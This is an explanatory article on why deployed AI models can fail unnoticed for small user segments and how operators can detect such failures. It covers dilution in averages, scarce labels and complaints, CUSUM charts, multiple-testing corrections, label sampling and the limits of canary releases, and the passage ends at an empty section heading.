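# Detecting failures of deployed AI models that affect only small, unmonitored groups of users

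## Why a failure in a small group of users goes unnoticed

A deployed AI model can work well for almost everyone but badly for a small group, and its operator may take months to find out. Operators monitor models mainly through averages, such as the share of requests that fail, the share of answers that users mark as bad, and the typical wait for a reply. These averages hardly change when one user in two hundred starts getting worse answers.

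Faults in AI models are also harder to notice than ordinary software faults. A broken web server returns error pages, which a program can count, but a faulty model usually still returns fluent output on time. In *Towards Observability for Production Machine Learning Pipelines*, Shankar and Parameswaran (2021) wrote that deployed models are hard to maintain partly because they fail silently and prompt feedback on their predictions is lacking. There is still little evidence on remedies. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources. Of the 78 that presented a monitoring method or tool, 45 gave no formal evaluation of it, and only nine evaluated it on a live system.

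On March 26, 2026, Anthropic changed its coding assistant, Claude Code, to drop older reasoning once when a user returned to a session left idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, the program dropped reasoning again on every later turn. The assistant became forgetful and repetitive, but only in sessions that had been idle that long. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10. According to the company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, two other changes reduced quality in other parts of the traffic that spring, user reports were at first hard to tell from normal variation in feedback, and neither staff use nor the company's test suites initially reproduced the problems.

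Failures like this last for four separate reasons. Averaging over all users dilutes them. Often nobody has recorded who belongs to the affected group, and often nobody knows which outputs were wrong. Complaints might make up for this missing information, but they are few, never come, or look like ordinary grumbling.

### Terms

A segment is a group of users or requests that share a trait, such as everyone who writes in Welsh or every request that one type of server handles. An aggregate metric is a measure averaged over all users, such as the overall failure rate. A label is a judgement of whether one output was right or wrong. It can come from a person, another model, or a later outcome, such as whether a patient returned to hospital.

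Several more terms come from site reliability engineering (SRE), Google's discipline for keeping large online services working through measurement and automation. A service level objective (SLO) is a target for the share of requests that must succeed over a period. The error budget is the share that may fail. Google's *Implementing SLOs* gives the example of a service with a 99.9% target that receives 3 million requests in four weeks, so 3,000 of them may fail. Google's *Embracing Risk* describes a practice in which teams may keep releasing new versions as long as some of the error budget remains.

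In a canary release, engineers launch a change to a small part of the traffic for a limited time and compare the results with those from the rest, called the control. A false alarm is an alert that goes off when nothing has gotten worse, and alert precision is the share of alerts that point to a real problem.

A basic service level objective (SLO) counts all requests equally. Three thousand errors spread over 3,000 people use up the same error budget as 3,000 errors that all affect the patients of one clinic. Google acknowledges that some requests matter more than others (a failed sign-up is worse than a failed background check for new email) but calls the overall success rate a reasonable approximation in many cases. The approximation works when a server is down for everyone, but not when a fault is confined to one segment of users.

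### Dilution

Dilution is the shrinking of a segment's failure rate when someone averages it with everyone else's. The formula is a weighted average:

overall rate = segment share × segment rate + remaining share × remaining rate

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 conversations a day, and one segment of users accounts for 5,000 of them, or 0.5%. At first, the failure rate is 2% both inside and outside the segment. Then a fault raises the segment's rate to 6%, while the rate for everyone else stays at 2%.

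- Before: 0.005 × 2% + 0.995 × 2% = 2.00%
- After: 0.005 × 6% + 0.995 × 2% = 2.02%

Failures in the segment have tripled from 100 to 300 a day, but the overall chart shows a rise only from 20,000 to 20,200. The change in the overall failure rate is the segment's share of traffic times the change in the segment's own rate, here 0.005 × 4 = 0.02 percentage points. A smaller segment therefore needs a proportionally larger rise in its failure rate to move the overall rate by the same amount.

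Even if every conversation in the segment failed, the overall failure rate would reach only 2.49%. A company with an SLO of 97.5% successful conversations would still meet it, and under the error budget rule its teams could keep releasing.

The overall failure rate can even improve. Suppose the change that broke the segment also lowered everyone else's failure rate from 2% to 1.97%. The overall rate would then be 1.99%, and the release would look like a small success.

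Making the alert on the overall rate more sensitive would not help much. Even with a perfect label for every conversation, chance alone typically moves the daily count of failures by about 140 in either direction, while the fault adds 200. In real services, holidays, product launches and news events also move the count. In *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025), an engineer at a financial technology firm says that it is easy to monitor when metrics go up or down, and that the tricky part is that "they naturally go up or down". An alert sensitive enough to detect a shift of 0.02 points would go off constantly, and people would stop reading it.

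In principle, splitting the average by group can reveal such a failure. In a worked example from Google's *Canarying Releases*, a new version fails on 20% of requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, so the overall error rate is 1% and the errors are "barely visible" on the chart of total traffic. The fault is obvious once the engineers plot each version separately. Small groups produce noisier numbers, and according to Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, alerts can become particularly sensitive to insignificant events when traffic is low. But a rise from 100 failures a day to 300 is large enough to notice.

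The failure in the canary example is easy to detect for two reasons that often don't hold elsewhere. The engineers chose which requests went to the new version, so they know who is in the group. And the failures are error codes, so a program can count them.

### No record, no label, few complaints

A team can split a metric by segment only if it has a record of who belongs to each one. Leest and colleagues ran seven focus groups with 37 practitioners in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce. In four of the seven, teams tracked metrics by subgroup. Seven self-reported accounts are far too few to estimate how common this is across the industry. The subgroups they tracked were geography, customer maturity, market segment and device type. Businesses already keep these categories for their own purposes, and a model may fail for a group that none of them identifies.

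Splitting results by subgroup helped the teams that did it. One team described a fault that caused more false positives in some subgroups and more false negatives in others. These errors can partly cancel out in an overall average of the model's predictions, but the mixed pattern across subgroups was an early hint of an internal fault. The cause turned out to be an outage in an upstream system.

Monitoring is worse for traits that matter ethically rather than commercially. Naveed and colleagues list fairness metrics among the things operators rarely monitor, even though 17 of their sources offer methods for fairness, safety or related concerns. Ten sources report privacy problems, such as that passing users' data to an outside monitoring service can breach an operator's own policies.

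A record of membership is useless, though, without labels showing whether responses were correct, and standard reliability measures do not provide them. In a worked example for a mobile game, Google's guide counts server error codes as failures and every other response as a success, so a confident wrong answer from a chatbot would count as a success. The guide also suggests checking correctness by feeding in data with known right answers, and adds that the test data must represent real data. A segment that nobody has thought about is the most likely to be missing from such a test set.

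The outcomes that show whether a model's predictions were right come late or not at all. Acting on a prediction can prevent the outcome that would have tested it. If a model flags a patient as at risk of readmission and the hospital intervenes early, the patient may never be readmitted, and the hospital can't tell whether the model was right. Open-ended chat is even harder to check because often no later event shows whether an answer was good.

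Even a large fault can persist when feedback is missing. A member of an e-commerce team told Leest and colleagues that a faulty filter had excluded a quarter of the team's data, and that the team noticed only after a few months, by the speaker's estimate. A quarter is too large a share for dilution to explain the delay.

A less expensive option is to have another model judge the outputs. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) tested this by planting errors in answers to 500 hard prompts and having two models revise the answers with and without a user's feedback. In cases where only the revision with feedback removed the error, a strong judge model chose between the two revisions. It picked the corrected answer only 54.6% of the time when the larger model had done the revising, and 80.9% of the time when the smaller model had.

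In a further test, the larger model acted as the judge. It chose correctly in 87.7% of cases where it could fix the planted error without feedback, and in 72.2% of cases where it had needed the feedback. So a model is a worse judge of errors it cannot fix on its own. Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not compare groups of users, so applying their result to small segments is an inference. But if a model does badly for a segment because it learned little about those users, a judge with similar training probably has the same gap, and its labels will be least reliable for that segment, where the operator most needs them.

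Users could also complain, but few do. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google. Over nine weeks, the developers gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to about 200 of some 36,000 turns (0.6%), in about 2% of conversations. If users rate failed conversations at the same 2% rate, the 200 extra failures a day in the running example would add four ratings a day to the roughly 400 from failures that happen anyway. Encouraging everyone to rate more wouldn't change that proportion, so complaints about the extra failures would still be diluted by complaints about the others.

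Ratings and short comments carry little detail. *Feedback by Design* (2026) summarises earlier research that found them noisy, sparse and skewed towards a crude yes or no. A thumbs-down does not identify the trait that the unhappy users share.

Some users don't complain because they don't know that anything is wrong. Nam and colleagues point out that a person can be satisfied with an answer that is plausible but subtly incorrect. Someone who has always had mediocre answers in their own language may have nothing better to compare them with.

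When users complain, the operator has to decide whether the complaints point to a new problem. If 2% of a million daily conversations normally fail, 20,000 go wrong each day, so even a healthy service gets some complaints. Anthropic had faced this problem before the Claude Code bug. In August and September 2025, users reported worse answers from Claude, and InfoQ (2025) reported that three infrastructure bugs had caused what first looked like normal variation in performance. Mistaking a bug for normal variation is understandable, but it infuriates users. After the 2026 episode, users complained of feeling "gaslit" by the company's response, according to Fortune (2026).

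### Four kinds of segment

How much each obstacle matters depends on what defines the segment.

Some segments are defined by a trait that users declare, such as their language setting or the plan they pay for. The operator already records these traits, so splitting the failure rate by plan may take one database query. The main obstacle is dilution in the overall failure rate, and the query removes it. Language is a partial exception, because a company without reviewers who read Welsh will also struggle to label the Welsh answers.

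Other segments depend on how a request was processed, such as which server handled it or whether the session had sat idle. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* gives an example from the 2025 episode, when some requests went to the wrong servers and the problems went unnoticed inside the company for too long. Misread complaints do the most damage in these segments because the users have no visible trait in common. They don't know which server they are on, and the same person can move in and out of the segment within a day. One user reports that the model has got worse, another replies that it works fine, and both are right. The cause may well be in the logs, but the complaints look so much like random variation that nobody has a reason to check.

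Many operators never record users' ethnicity or disability, often for good privacy reasons. Without that record, an operator could know which outputs were wrong and still be unable to work out whether the errors mostly affect disabled users.

The last kind of group is a combination of traits that nobody has named, such as older people who dictate to a cheap phone in a regional accent. The logs may record each trait, and the users may even be complaining, but no one has thought to look at the traits together. Researchers call a related problem hidden stratification, in which good average performance conceals poor performance in a subgroup. Twenty yes-or-no traits give 760 groups defined by two traits and 9,120 defined by three, so the practical approach is to collect outputs that are known to be wrong and look for what they share. Missing labels are therefore the worst obstacle here, because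 without them a team can only guess which groups to check.

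## How much data it takes to see a small group's failure

Suppose the operator in the running example can identify the segment's conversations and label some of them. The segment's failure rate has risen from 2% to 6%, but a few bad answers in a row are weak evidence of a fault, because they can also occur by chance at the 2% rate. The operator can use statistical theory to calculate how many labels it takes to distinguish a fault from chance, and how that number grows with many segments to watch or a need for fewer false alarms.

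### A single test

The simplest method is to label a fixed number of the segment's conversations, count the failures and raise an alert if the count reaches a limit. Suppose the operator accepts a 0.1% chance of a false alarm per batch and wants a 90% chance (the power of the test) of catching a 6% failure rate. If the conversations are independent, the operator can calculate from the binomial distribution that this takes a batch of about 410 conversations and a limit of 19 failures. A batch of that size averages 8 failures in a healthy segment and about 25 in a faulty one.

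The textbook method of approximating the binomial distribution with a bell curve gives only about 340. That is too few because, when failures are rare, very high failure counts are more common than a bell curve predicts.

If the operator labels a random 1% of all traffic, or 10,000 conversations a day, only 50 of them come from the segment, and collecting 410 takes about eight days. If the operator labels everything, it takes about two hours. The segment produces enough conversations, but the operator labels too few of them. Detecting a smaller fault, such as a rise from 2% to 4%, takes more than three times as many labels as detecting a rise from 2% to 6%.

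### Keeping a running score

Fixed batches waste time. When a fault begins halfway through a batch, the good conversations from the first half dilute the bad ones from the second. A cumulative sum chart (CUSUM), which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, avoids this by updating a score after every observation. Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020), in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, give the version for outcomes that either pass or fail. For a rise from 2% to 6% it works like this:

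1. Start the score at zero.
2. After a failure, add ln(0.06/0.02), or about 1.10. After a success, add ln(0.94/0.98), which is about −0.042. Each step is the logarithm of how much likelier that result is at a 6% failure rate than at 2%.
3. If the score falls below zero, set it back to zero.
4. Raise an alert when the score passes a threshold.

It takes about 26 successes to cancel one failure. A healthy segment fails once in 50 conversations, so its score keeps sinking back to zero. A broken one fails about once in 17, so its score climbs. The average climb per conversation is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

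0.06 × ln(0.06/0.02) + 0.94 × ln(0.94/0.98) ≈ 0.0267

In 1971 the statistician Gary Lorden proved a limit on how fast any such method can be. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, review this result and its successors. As an approximation, it reads:

detection delay ≈ ln(mean observations between false alarms) ÷ divergence

The detection delay is the evidence an alert requires divided by the evidence each conversation supplies. With one false alarm per 100,000 conversations, the delay is 11.5 ÷ 0.0267, or about 430 conversations. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about 86 conversations. At 50 labeled conversations a day, detection takes almost nine days.

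The formula predicts differences better than totals. Halme and Koivunen point out that a threshold of ln(100,000) guarantees *at least* 100,000 observations between false alarms, and that finding the exact threshold usually takes simulation. The guarantee is very cautious in this example, where the real interval at that threshold is several million conversations. A chart tuned to exactly one false alarm per 100,000 conversations would catch the fault after roughly 250 conversations. The extra 86 is more dependable. In a simulation by Halme and Koivunen, the delay rose linearly with the logarithm of the false-alarm interval, at the slope the formula predicts.

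The divergence also shows how much evidence is lost by pooling the segment with other traffic. When the overall rate moves from 2.00% to 2.02%, the divergence is about one millionth. A labelled conversation from the segment therefore provides about 26,000 times as much evidence as one from the traffic as a whole. Total traffic supplies only 200 times as many conversations, far too few to make up the difference.

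A pass-or-fail label provides little evidence. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) estimates a divergence of about 3.5 per token (a word or piece of a word) for a set of 33 signals that mark where a language model starts to make things up. That is 130 times the figure here. An operator with richer signals could need far fewer observations if the fault affects those signals.

Setting up the chart also requires guessing how bad the fault will be. If the rate rises only to 4%, a chart tuned for 4% takes about 1,450 conversations to raise an alert, but the chart tuned for 6% takes about 2,900. If the new rate is below about 3.7%, the 6% chart's score tends to fall, so it raises an alert only by chance. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, a chart that instead estimates the size of the change from the data comes close to the shortest possible delay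 when false alarms are rare.

Some groups are too small for monitoring to detect a failure reliably. Hubig and colleagues simulated CUSUM charts for German hospitals, where a small hospital had about seven patients a year for a given quality measure. Most of the small hospitals' charts raised no alert within the year, even though the simulated care had got worse.

### A thousand segments at once

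Suppose the operator now monitors 1,000 segments instead of one, running one test per segment every morning, each with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm. That produces one false alarm a day on average, or about 30 a month. If one segment breaks each month, about one alert in 31 is genuine, so alert precision is about 3%.

The oldest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm chance by the number of tests. Each of the 1,000 tests then has a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, and the whole set produces one about every three years. To keep its 90% power, each test needs roughly 740 labels instead of 410. The same correction raises each CUSUM threshold by ln(1,000), which adds about 260 conversations to each detection delay. An operator could also choose a looser limit of one false alarm a month across all the segments, in which case about half of the alerts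 would be real.

False discovery rate control instead limits the expected share of alerts that are false, so it allows a few false alerts when there are many true ones. The usual procedure ranks the results from strongest to weakest and relaxes the standard as it moves down the list. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, compare these methods on a programme for premature babies at eight sites. Separate tests found an effect at seven sites, the Bonferroni correction left five, and false discovery rate control left six.

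For continuous monitoring, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, simulated 100 data streams and compared uncorrected charts with corrected ones. They measured how often each method raised any alarm over 400 observations when nothing had changed, and how many observations each method needed after a change to flag 80% of the affected streams.

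| Method | Runs with a false alarm | Delay, 10 streams changed | Delay, 50 streams changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate charts, not corrected for the number of streams | 97% | 61 | 68 |
| Bonferroni-type correction | 3% | 104 | 112 |
| False-discovery-type correction | 3% | 85 | 77 |

The false-discovery method is faster than Bonferroni when many segments have changed, because strong evidence in some segments lowers the threshold for the others. When only one segment has strong evidence, its threshold is the same as Bonferroni's, so an operator worried about isolated failures gains little from the newer method.

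Dandapanthula and Ramdas also prove that a chart that eventually raises a false alarm can't guarantee a low share of false alerts when the first one arrives. If nothing has changed, that first alert is false no matter how long it took. Their methods instead limit the error in proportion to the expected time spent monitoring.

Partial pooling leaves the alert threshold alone and changes the estimates. Analysts often drop very small groups or merge them into an "other" category, according to *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024). Partial pooling keeps them but pulls each group's estimate towards what the other groups suggest, and it pulls hardest where data are scarce. In a common version, the weight on a segment's own data is

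A ÷ (A + σ²)

where A is how much true rates vary between segments and σ² is the chance variation in this segment's measured rate, both expressed as variances.

Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, compared pooled and separate estimates of language models' accuracy by topic. The pooled estimates had 30% lower squared error on average, and their confidence intervals were about 20% narrower.

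That improvement is an average over all groups, though, and it doesn't hold for the group an operator most wants to find. Suppose true failure rates vary between segments by about one percentage point, and 50 labels from the broken segment include three failures, or 6%. Chance alone moves a rate based on 50 labels by about two points, so pooling gives the segment's own data a weight of only 20% and estimates a failure rate of 2.8%. With 30 failures in 500 labels, the estimate is 4.9%. Pooling therefore also hides some real failures in small segments when it suppresses false alarms from them. The stated uncertainty can mislead as well. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) simulated school test results and found that a standard pooling model's 95% intervals contained the true value only 72% of the time in one set of conditions.

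### A real system with thousands of charts

England's National Health Service has had monitoring of this kind since 2007. A unit at Imperial College London keeps CUSUM charts of patient deaths for 122 diagnosis and procedure groups at around 135 hospital trusts (NHS organisations that each run one or more hospitals), which makes up to about 16,000 charts. Each chart has a threshold that gives a 0.1% chance of a false alarm per year, so chance alone should produce at most about 16 alerts a year. If the chance were 0.1% per day instead, there would be about 16 false alarms a day.

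*National hospital mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018) counted 860 alerts between April 2007 and October 2016. That is about 90 a year, so most were probably not statistical flukes. It is harder to tell whether they pointed to bad care. The regulator pursued 154 of the 204 alerts in a sample from 2011 to 2013. Hospitals found care that could be improved in 69% of the pursued cases, and in 25% they thought the failings might have affected patients' outcomes.

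Between a quarter and two thirds of the alerts therefore pointed to a real problem, depending on what counts as one. The higher figure is probably too high, because reviewers who read almost any set of patient notes closely may find something to improve, and the study had no reviews from hospitals without alerts for comparison. Even the lower figure is far above the 3% in the example, which suggests that strict thresholds can make thousands of charts usable.

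This strictness means that problems in small groups can go unreported, because the unit doesn't send an alert when it expected fewer than five deaths. The statistics were also only part of the delay, since a median of 15 weeks passed between a chart crossing its threshold and a letter reaching the hospital.

### Choosing which conversations to label

A random sample gives each segment labels in proportion to its size, so small segments get too few to monitor well. Stratified sampling instead sets a quota for each segment. In the running example, the operator could take 410 of the day's 10,000 labels (about 4%) from the one segment and have enough for the single test in one day instead of eight. To calculate the overall failure rate, the operator then has to weight each segment's failure rate by its true share of traffic, or the oversampled segments will distort the result.

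Quotas work well when the operator is worried about only a few segments. An operator who splits 10,000 labels a day evenly across 1,000 non-overlapping segments gets ten a day from each, and needs about six weeks to collect 430 from the broken one.

A better approach is to use the results so far to choose where to look next. Halme and Koivunen describe a rule from the statistician Vladimir Dragalin, which is to monitor one data stream until its CUSUM score reaches the alert threshold or falls to zero, and to move to the next stream if it falls to zero. In the running example, the rule leaves a healthy segment after a single good answer 98% of the time, and uses about two labels per visit on average. About one visit in 25 to the broken segment ends in an alert. By a rough calculation, the rule would find the fault after 55,000 labels, or between five and six days.

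This assumes the operator can see each label before choosing the next conversation, which is realistic when a model is the judge but not when reviewers work in weekly batches. Neither quotas nor Dragalin's rule can help a segment that isn't on the list.

### Checking at any time, with few labels or none

The single test's 0.1% false-alarm rate holds only if the operator checks the count once, at the end. An operator who checks after every label and stops when the count looks bad will raise more false alarms. Anytime-valid tests allow constant checking. Many of them use testing by betting, which *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) applies to deployed models. An imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and bets against the claim that the failure rate is 2%, at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. If it is true, the chance of reaching 1,000 dollars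 is at most one in 1,000, however long the betting goes on.

Such a strong guarantee makes late faults harder to catch. A gambler who has lost steadily during months of healthy service has almost nothing left to bet when the fault begins. Dandapanthula and Ramdas describe a fix that sets aside a little money for each possible starting time, with less for later ones. In one version, a fault that begins at the 10,000th labelled conversation would take about 690 more conversations to detect than it would with no penalty on the starting time. CUSUM has no such penalty because it isn't designed to prevent false alarms forever, and one will eventually occur.

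Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) published a method that puts anytime-valid bounds on a model's average error since monitoring began. It raises an alert when the lower bound on that average exceeds the upper bound on the earlier error rate by more than a set tolerance. The method assumes nothing about the type of change but needs true labels immediately, according to *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024).

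Its running average also dilutes a late fault with the segment's own earlier results. After 10,000 healthy conversations with a 2% failure rate, a segment that starts failing at 6% needs about 3,300 more conversations before its running average passes 3%. With a tolerance of one percentage point, no alert would be justified before then. To catch late faults quickly, an operator would have to restart the average from time to time and allow for the extra false alarms.

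*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the need for true labels by also using a model as a judge. The method measures the failure rate from the judge's labels, then corrects it by the judge's average error on a few conversations with true labels. This correction removes the judge's bias however poor the judge is, although a poor judge saves less time.

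In their test on a small question-answering model, each time step had one true label and 15 unlabelled answers, and harder questions began at step 200. The combined method raised an alert at about step 500, or about 450 with the strongest judge, compared with 530 using true labels alone. These gains are modest. The correction also works for a segment only if some of the true labels come from that segment, because a correction estimated on other users would miss any weakness the judge has with this group.

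Detecting failures without any labels in production relies more heavily on assumptions. Amoukou and colleagues train a second model to predict, from each input, whether the main model will make a large error, and then track the share of inputs it flags. Their guarantee against false alarms depends on the share of wrongly flagged inputs being no higher in production than in the earlier labelled data. They don't claim this always holds exactly, but they found only small violations in realistic tests. In those tests, they withheld most of the training data for certain subgroups and then included those subgroups in production, so the method can detect an increase in users from a group the model serves badly.

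An error predictor that takes only the questions as input would probably miss a fault like the one in the running example. The users and their questions stay the same while the answers get worse, so its predictions wouldn't change. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) proposes a different label-free method, based on disagreement between models, but its guarantees also hold only under certain assumptions.

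Formal monitoring of any kind seems to be rare even in medicine. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review which found that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US regulator had a plan for monitoring after release.

### What the calculations take for granted

These delays hold only if the operator knows the segment and has drawn its boundary correctly. If only half of the people recorded in a segment have the trait that triggers the fault, the segment's measured rate rises to 4% instead of 6%, and the CUSUM delay grows from 430 to about 1,450, even if the chart is tuned for the smaller rise.

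They also assume correct labels. Suppose a judge wrongly fails 5% of good answers and misses 20% of bad ones. The rise from 2% to 6% then looks like a rise from 6.5% to 9.5%, and detection takes about four times as long. If the judge changes, the chart may raise an alert when the service is fine. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, a study of maternity records, advises investigators to check the data for accuracy first. The English hospitals found problems with how staff had coded patients' records in half of the cases the regulator pursued.

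The formulas also assume that conversations are independent. Four hundred conversations from 20 heavy users provide less evidence than 400 from different people, because one person may repeat the same odd request and get the same failure each time.

A stable baseline is the assumption most likely to fail in an ordinary week. If a holiday or a product launch pushes the segment's healthy failure rate from 2% to 3%, the chart in the example will raise false alarms hundreds of times as often. At 4%, the chart's score drifts upwards until it raises a false alarm. An operator can learn the usual weekly pattern and adjust for it, but past data can't predict every disturbance. Comparing the segment with similar users at the same moment is more robust, because a holiday affects both groups.

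## Canary releases: what a trial on part of the traffic can catch

A canary release compares similar users on the old and new versions at the same time, so a lasting difference between the two groups probably comes from the change. Operators already run these trials to catch crashes and slow responses. Whether they can also catch a fault in a small segment depends mostly on how many of the segment's conversations are in the trial and how many of those the operator labels.

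### The procedure

Google's guide sets out a procedure that comes down to five steps:

1. Choose who gets the new version, and for how long. The trial has to be large and long enough to include the normal variety of requests. A team that releases daily can't run week-long canaries, because the guide strongly advises running only one at a time.
2. Keep everyone else on the old version as the control, and compare the two over the same period. A team that replaces the whole system on a Monday and compares "before" with "after" may be comparing a weekend with a working day.
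3. Rank the available metrics by how well they indicate problems that users would notice, and use the top few, perhaps no more than a dozen.
4. Widen the trial in stages. The first stage is small and relies on the clearest signs of trouble, such as crashes and failed requests. Later stages have enough traffic for noisier metrics.
5. If the canary does much worse than the control, stop and restore the old version, or call in an engineer.

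In the guide's example above, splitting the error rate by version revealed a faulty release that the overall rate of 1% had hidden. Sending that release only 5% of the traffic also limited the damage, since the fault used up the error budget a twentieth as fast as it would have in a full release.

Large companies automate the comparison. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes a system at Google that checked hundreds of thousands of changes a day and passed or failed each one. Davidovič and Beyer believed it had prevented hundreds of serious outages, but wrote that its effect was very hard to measure. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system that every code and configuration change at Meta must pass, including changes to machine learning services.

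### Counting the segment's conversations

Splitting the metric by version is not enough to reveal a fault in a small segment. In the running example, the segment makes up 0.5% of the canary's traffic, the same share as in all traffic, so the fault raises the canary's failure rate only from 2.00% to 2.02%. A 5% canary handles 50,000 conversations a day. The fault adds ten failures a day to the usual 1,000, but chance alone typically moves that count by about 31. Detecting the rise reliably would take about 9.4 million canary conversations, or more than six months, even if the operator labelled every one.

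The operator therefore has to split the results by version and by segment. A 5% canary receives 250 of the segment's conversations a day. The fixed-size test described earlier needs 410 labels, which takes under two days if the operator labels every conversation and about 164 days if it labels 1%. If the operator labels every conversation, comparing the segment with its own control group instead of a known 2% rate takes roughly a tenth longer.

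Many trials start with much less than 5% of the traffic. In a talk for engineers, *Canary Evaluation (for fun and profit)*, Yakimenko (2020) recommends stages that grow roughly exponentially and shows 0.1% and 1% as the first two.

| Canary's share of traffic | Segment's conversations per day | Time to 410 labels if all are labelled | Time to 410 labels if 1% are labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5 | 82 days | 22 years |
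| 1% | 50 | 8 days | 2.2 years |
| 5% | 250 | 1.6 days | 164 days |
| 50% | 2,500 | 4 hours | 16 days |

The test needs 410 labelled conversations at any canary size, so a larger canary completes it sooner without exposing the segment to more bad answers. At a 6% failure rate, those conversations include about 16 more failures than usual. The labelling rate matters much more. If the operator labels only 1% of conversations, about 41,000 of the segment's conversations pass through the canary before the test is complete, with about 1,640 extra failures. The reason to start small is to protect everyone else from faults that affect all users. An operator could keep the first stages small and then hold the release at 50% for a day to check the segments.

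Published advice on canaries for language models is recent and doesn't fit small segments well. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends giving a changed prompt 5–10% of traffic and watching response times, error rates and user feedback for 24 to 48 hours. A trial on 5% of traffic for 24 hours would include 250 of the segment's conversations, and an operator who labeled them all would catch the fault about 64% of the time. A trial on 10% for 48 hours would include 1,000, which is plenty. But if the operator labels 1% of traffic, the trial produces between two and ten labels from the segment, and even ten are too few to distinguish a 6% failure rate from 2%.

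*Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes a design for business systems that comes closer to full labelling. The new version gets a share of traffic, such as 10%, while software continuously scores both versions. If the new version's metrics get worse, the system automatically restores the old one. A live trial is useful because, as the paper points out, a fix can do well on a curated test set and still do worse on unusual real documents. But if those documents come mostly from one segment, the overall score can dilute the problem, and the scoring software may be least reliable for that segment.

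Some segments are too small for a canary release to test reliably. If the operator randomly assigns 5% of users to the canary, there is a 36% chance that it includes nobody from a clinic with 20 users.

### Faults that pass the comparison

Some faults take longer to appear than the trial lasts. The Claude Code bug described earlier affected only sessions that had sat idle for over an hour, so a 30-minute canary of fresh sessions, however large, could not have shown it. A short trial may also include too few conversations from a small group. Davidovič and Beyer wrote that their system needed at least five minutes of data, but in five minutes a 5% canary would receive, on average, less than one conversation from the segment in the running example.

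A fault can also go unnoticed during a rollout because nothing triggers it. On May 29, 2025, Google Cloud released a new feature for checking customers' quotas. According to the company's incident report, quoted in Simon Willison's Weblog (2025), the feature was rolled out region by region, but nothing during the rollout triggered the faulty code. The outage came two weeks later, on June 12, after a policy change (Surfing Complexity, *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up*, 2025). That outage was large and wasn't caused by an AI model, but a model with seasonal users could have the same problem. If a June update damages a chatbot's answers about one country's tax forms, few people may ask about those forms until the following spring.

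Other failures begin without any release. For example, an unchanged model can start giving worse answers to the people affected when a new slang term spreads or a benefits office changes its rules. A canary won't reveal this because none is running, and even if one were, both versions would probably get worse together. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that canary releases of models have received little formal study under these conditions. The usual response to changing data is to retrain the model, but the paper warns that the change may corrupt the retrained version too.

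A canary release tests whether the new version is worse than the old one, so it misses any fault that both versions share. A model that has always served Welsh speakers badly can keep passing with each new version. Google's guide recommends also checking absolute measures, such as service-level objectives (SLOs). To catch this fault, the operator would need a separate SLO for Welsh speakers.

The canary and control groups can also affect each other. In the guide's example, a user's first request goes to the canary, and the reply changes the user's second request, which goes to the control. Chatbots are especially prone to this because the model rereads earlier answers before writing the next one. If the operator assigns each message separately, a bad answer from the new version can make the old version's next reply worse, so the difference between them looks smaller. Assigning each conversation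 or user to a single version avoids most of this.

The advice to use no more than a dozen metrics conflicts with monitoring by segment. Google's reasons for it are practical. Someone has to define acceptable behaviour for each metric and keep the definition up to date, and badly maintained checks make engineers distrust the process. Adding checks also blocks more good releases, because in the system that Davidovič and Beyer described, a release failed if any check failed. If each check has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, a dozen would block 1.2% of good releases, and one for each of 1,000 segments would block 63%. The stricter threshold worked out earlier for 1,000 segments fixes this but needs about 740 labels per segment, which would take three days to collect from a fully labelled 5% canary.

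KL and colleagues report that some checks on small groups at Meta crossed their thresholds at random, and that people who write checks can switch them off for the smallest canaries, which have too little data to draw a conclusion. In the running example, a healthy segment averages five failures a day in a 5% canary, and a day with three or eight would not be unusual. Switching the check off at that stage is sensible, as long as it runs at a later one.

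Over one year, Meta cut its false positive rate from 12.1% to 2.7%, partly by letting engineers test each proposed check against 30 days of past data. But most teams never changed the default checks, which covered measures such as processor use, crashes and error ratios. A check on answers in Welsh, for example, would exist only if somebody had written one. Improving the defaults did more overall than helping individual teams write better checks, so an operator who wants monitoring by segment should probably build it into the defaults.

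Some operators already split results by customer. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) describes tracking response times and processing speed for each tenant (a customer of a shared system) and comparing every release with the one before. Speed is far easier to split by customer than correctness because measuring it requires no labels. The paper also warns that AI agents behave differently from one run to the next, so engineers have to separate real deterioration from ordinary variation.

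### A trial with the wrong measure

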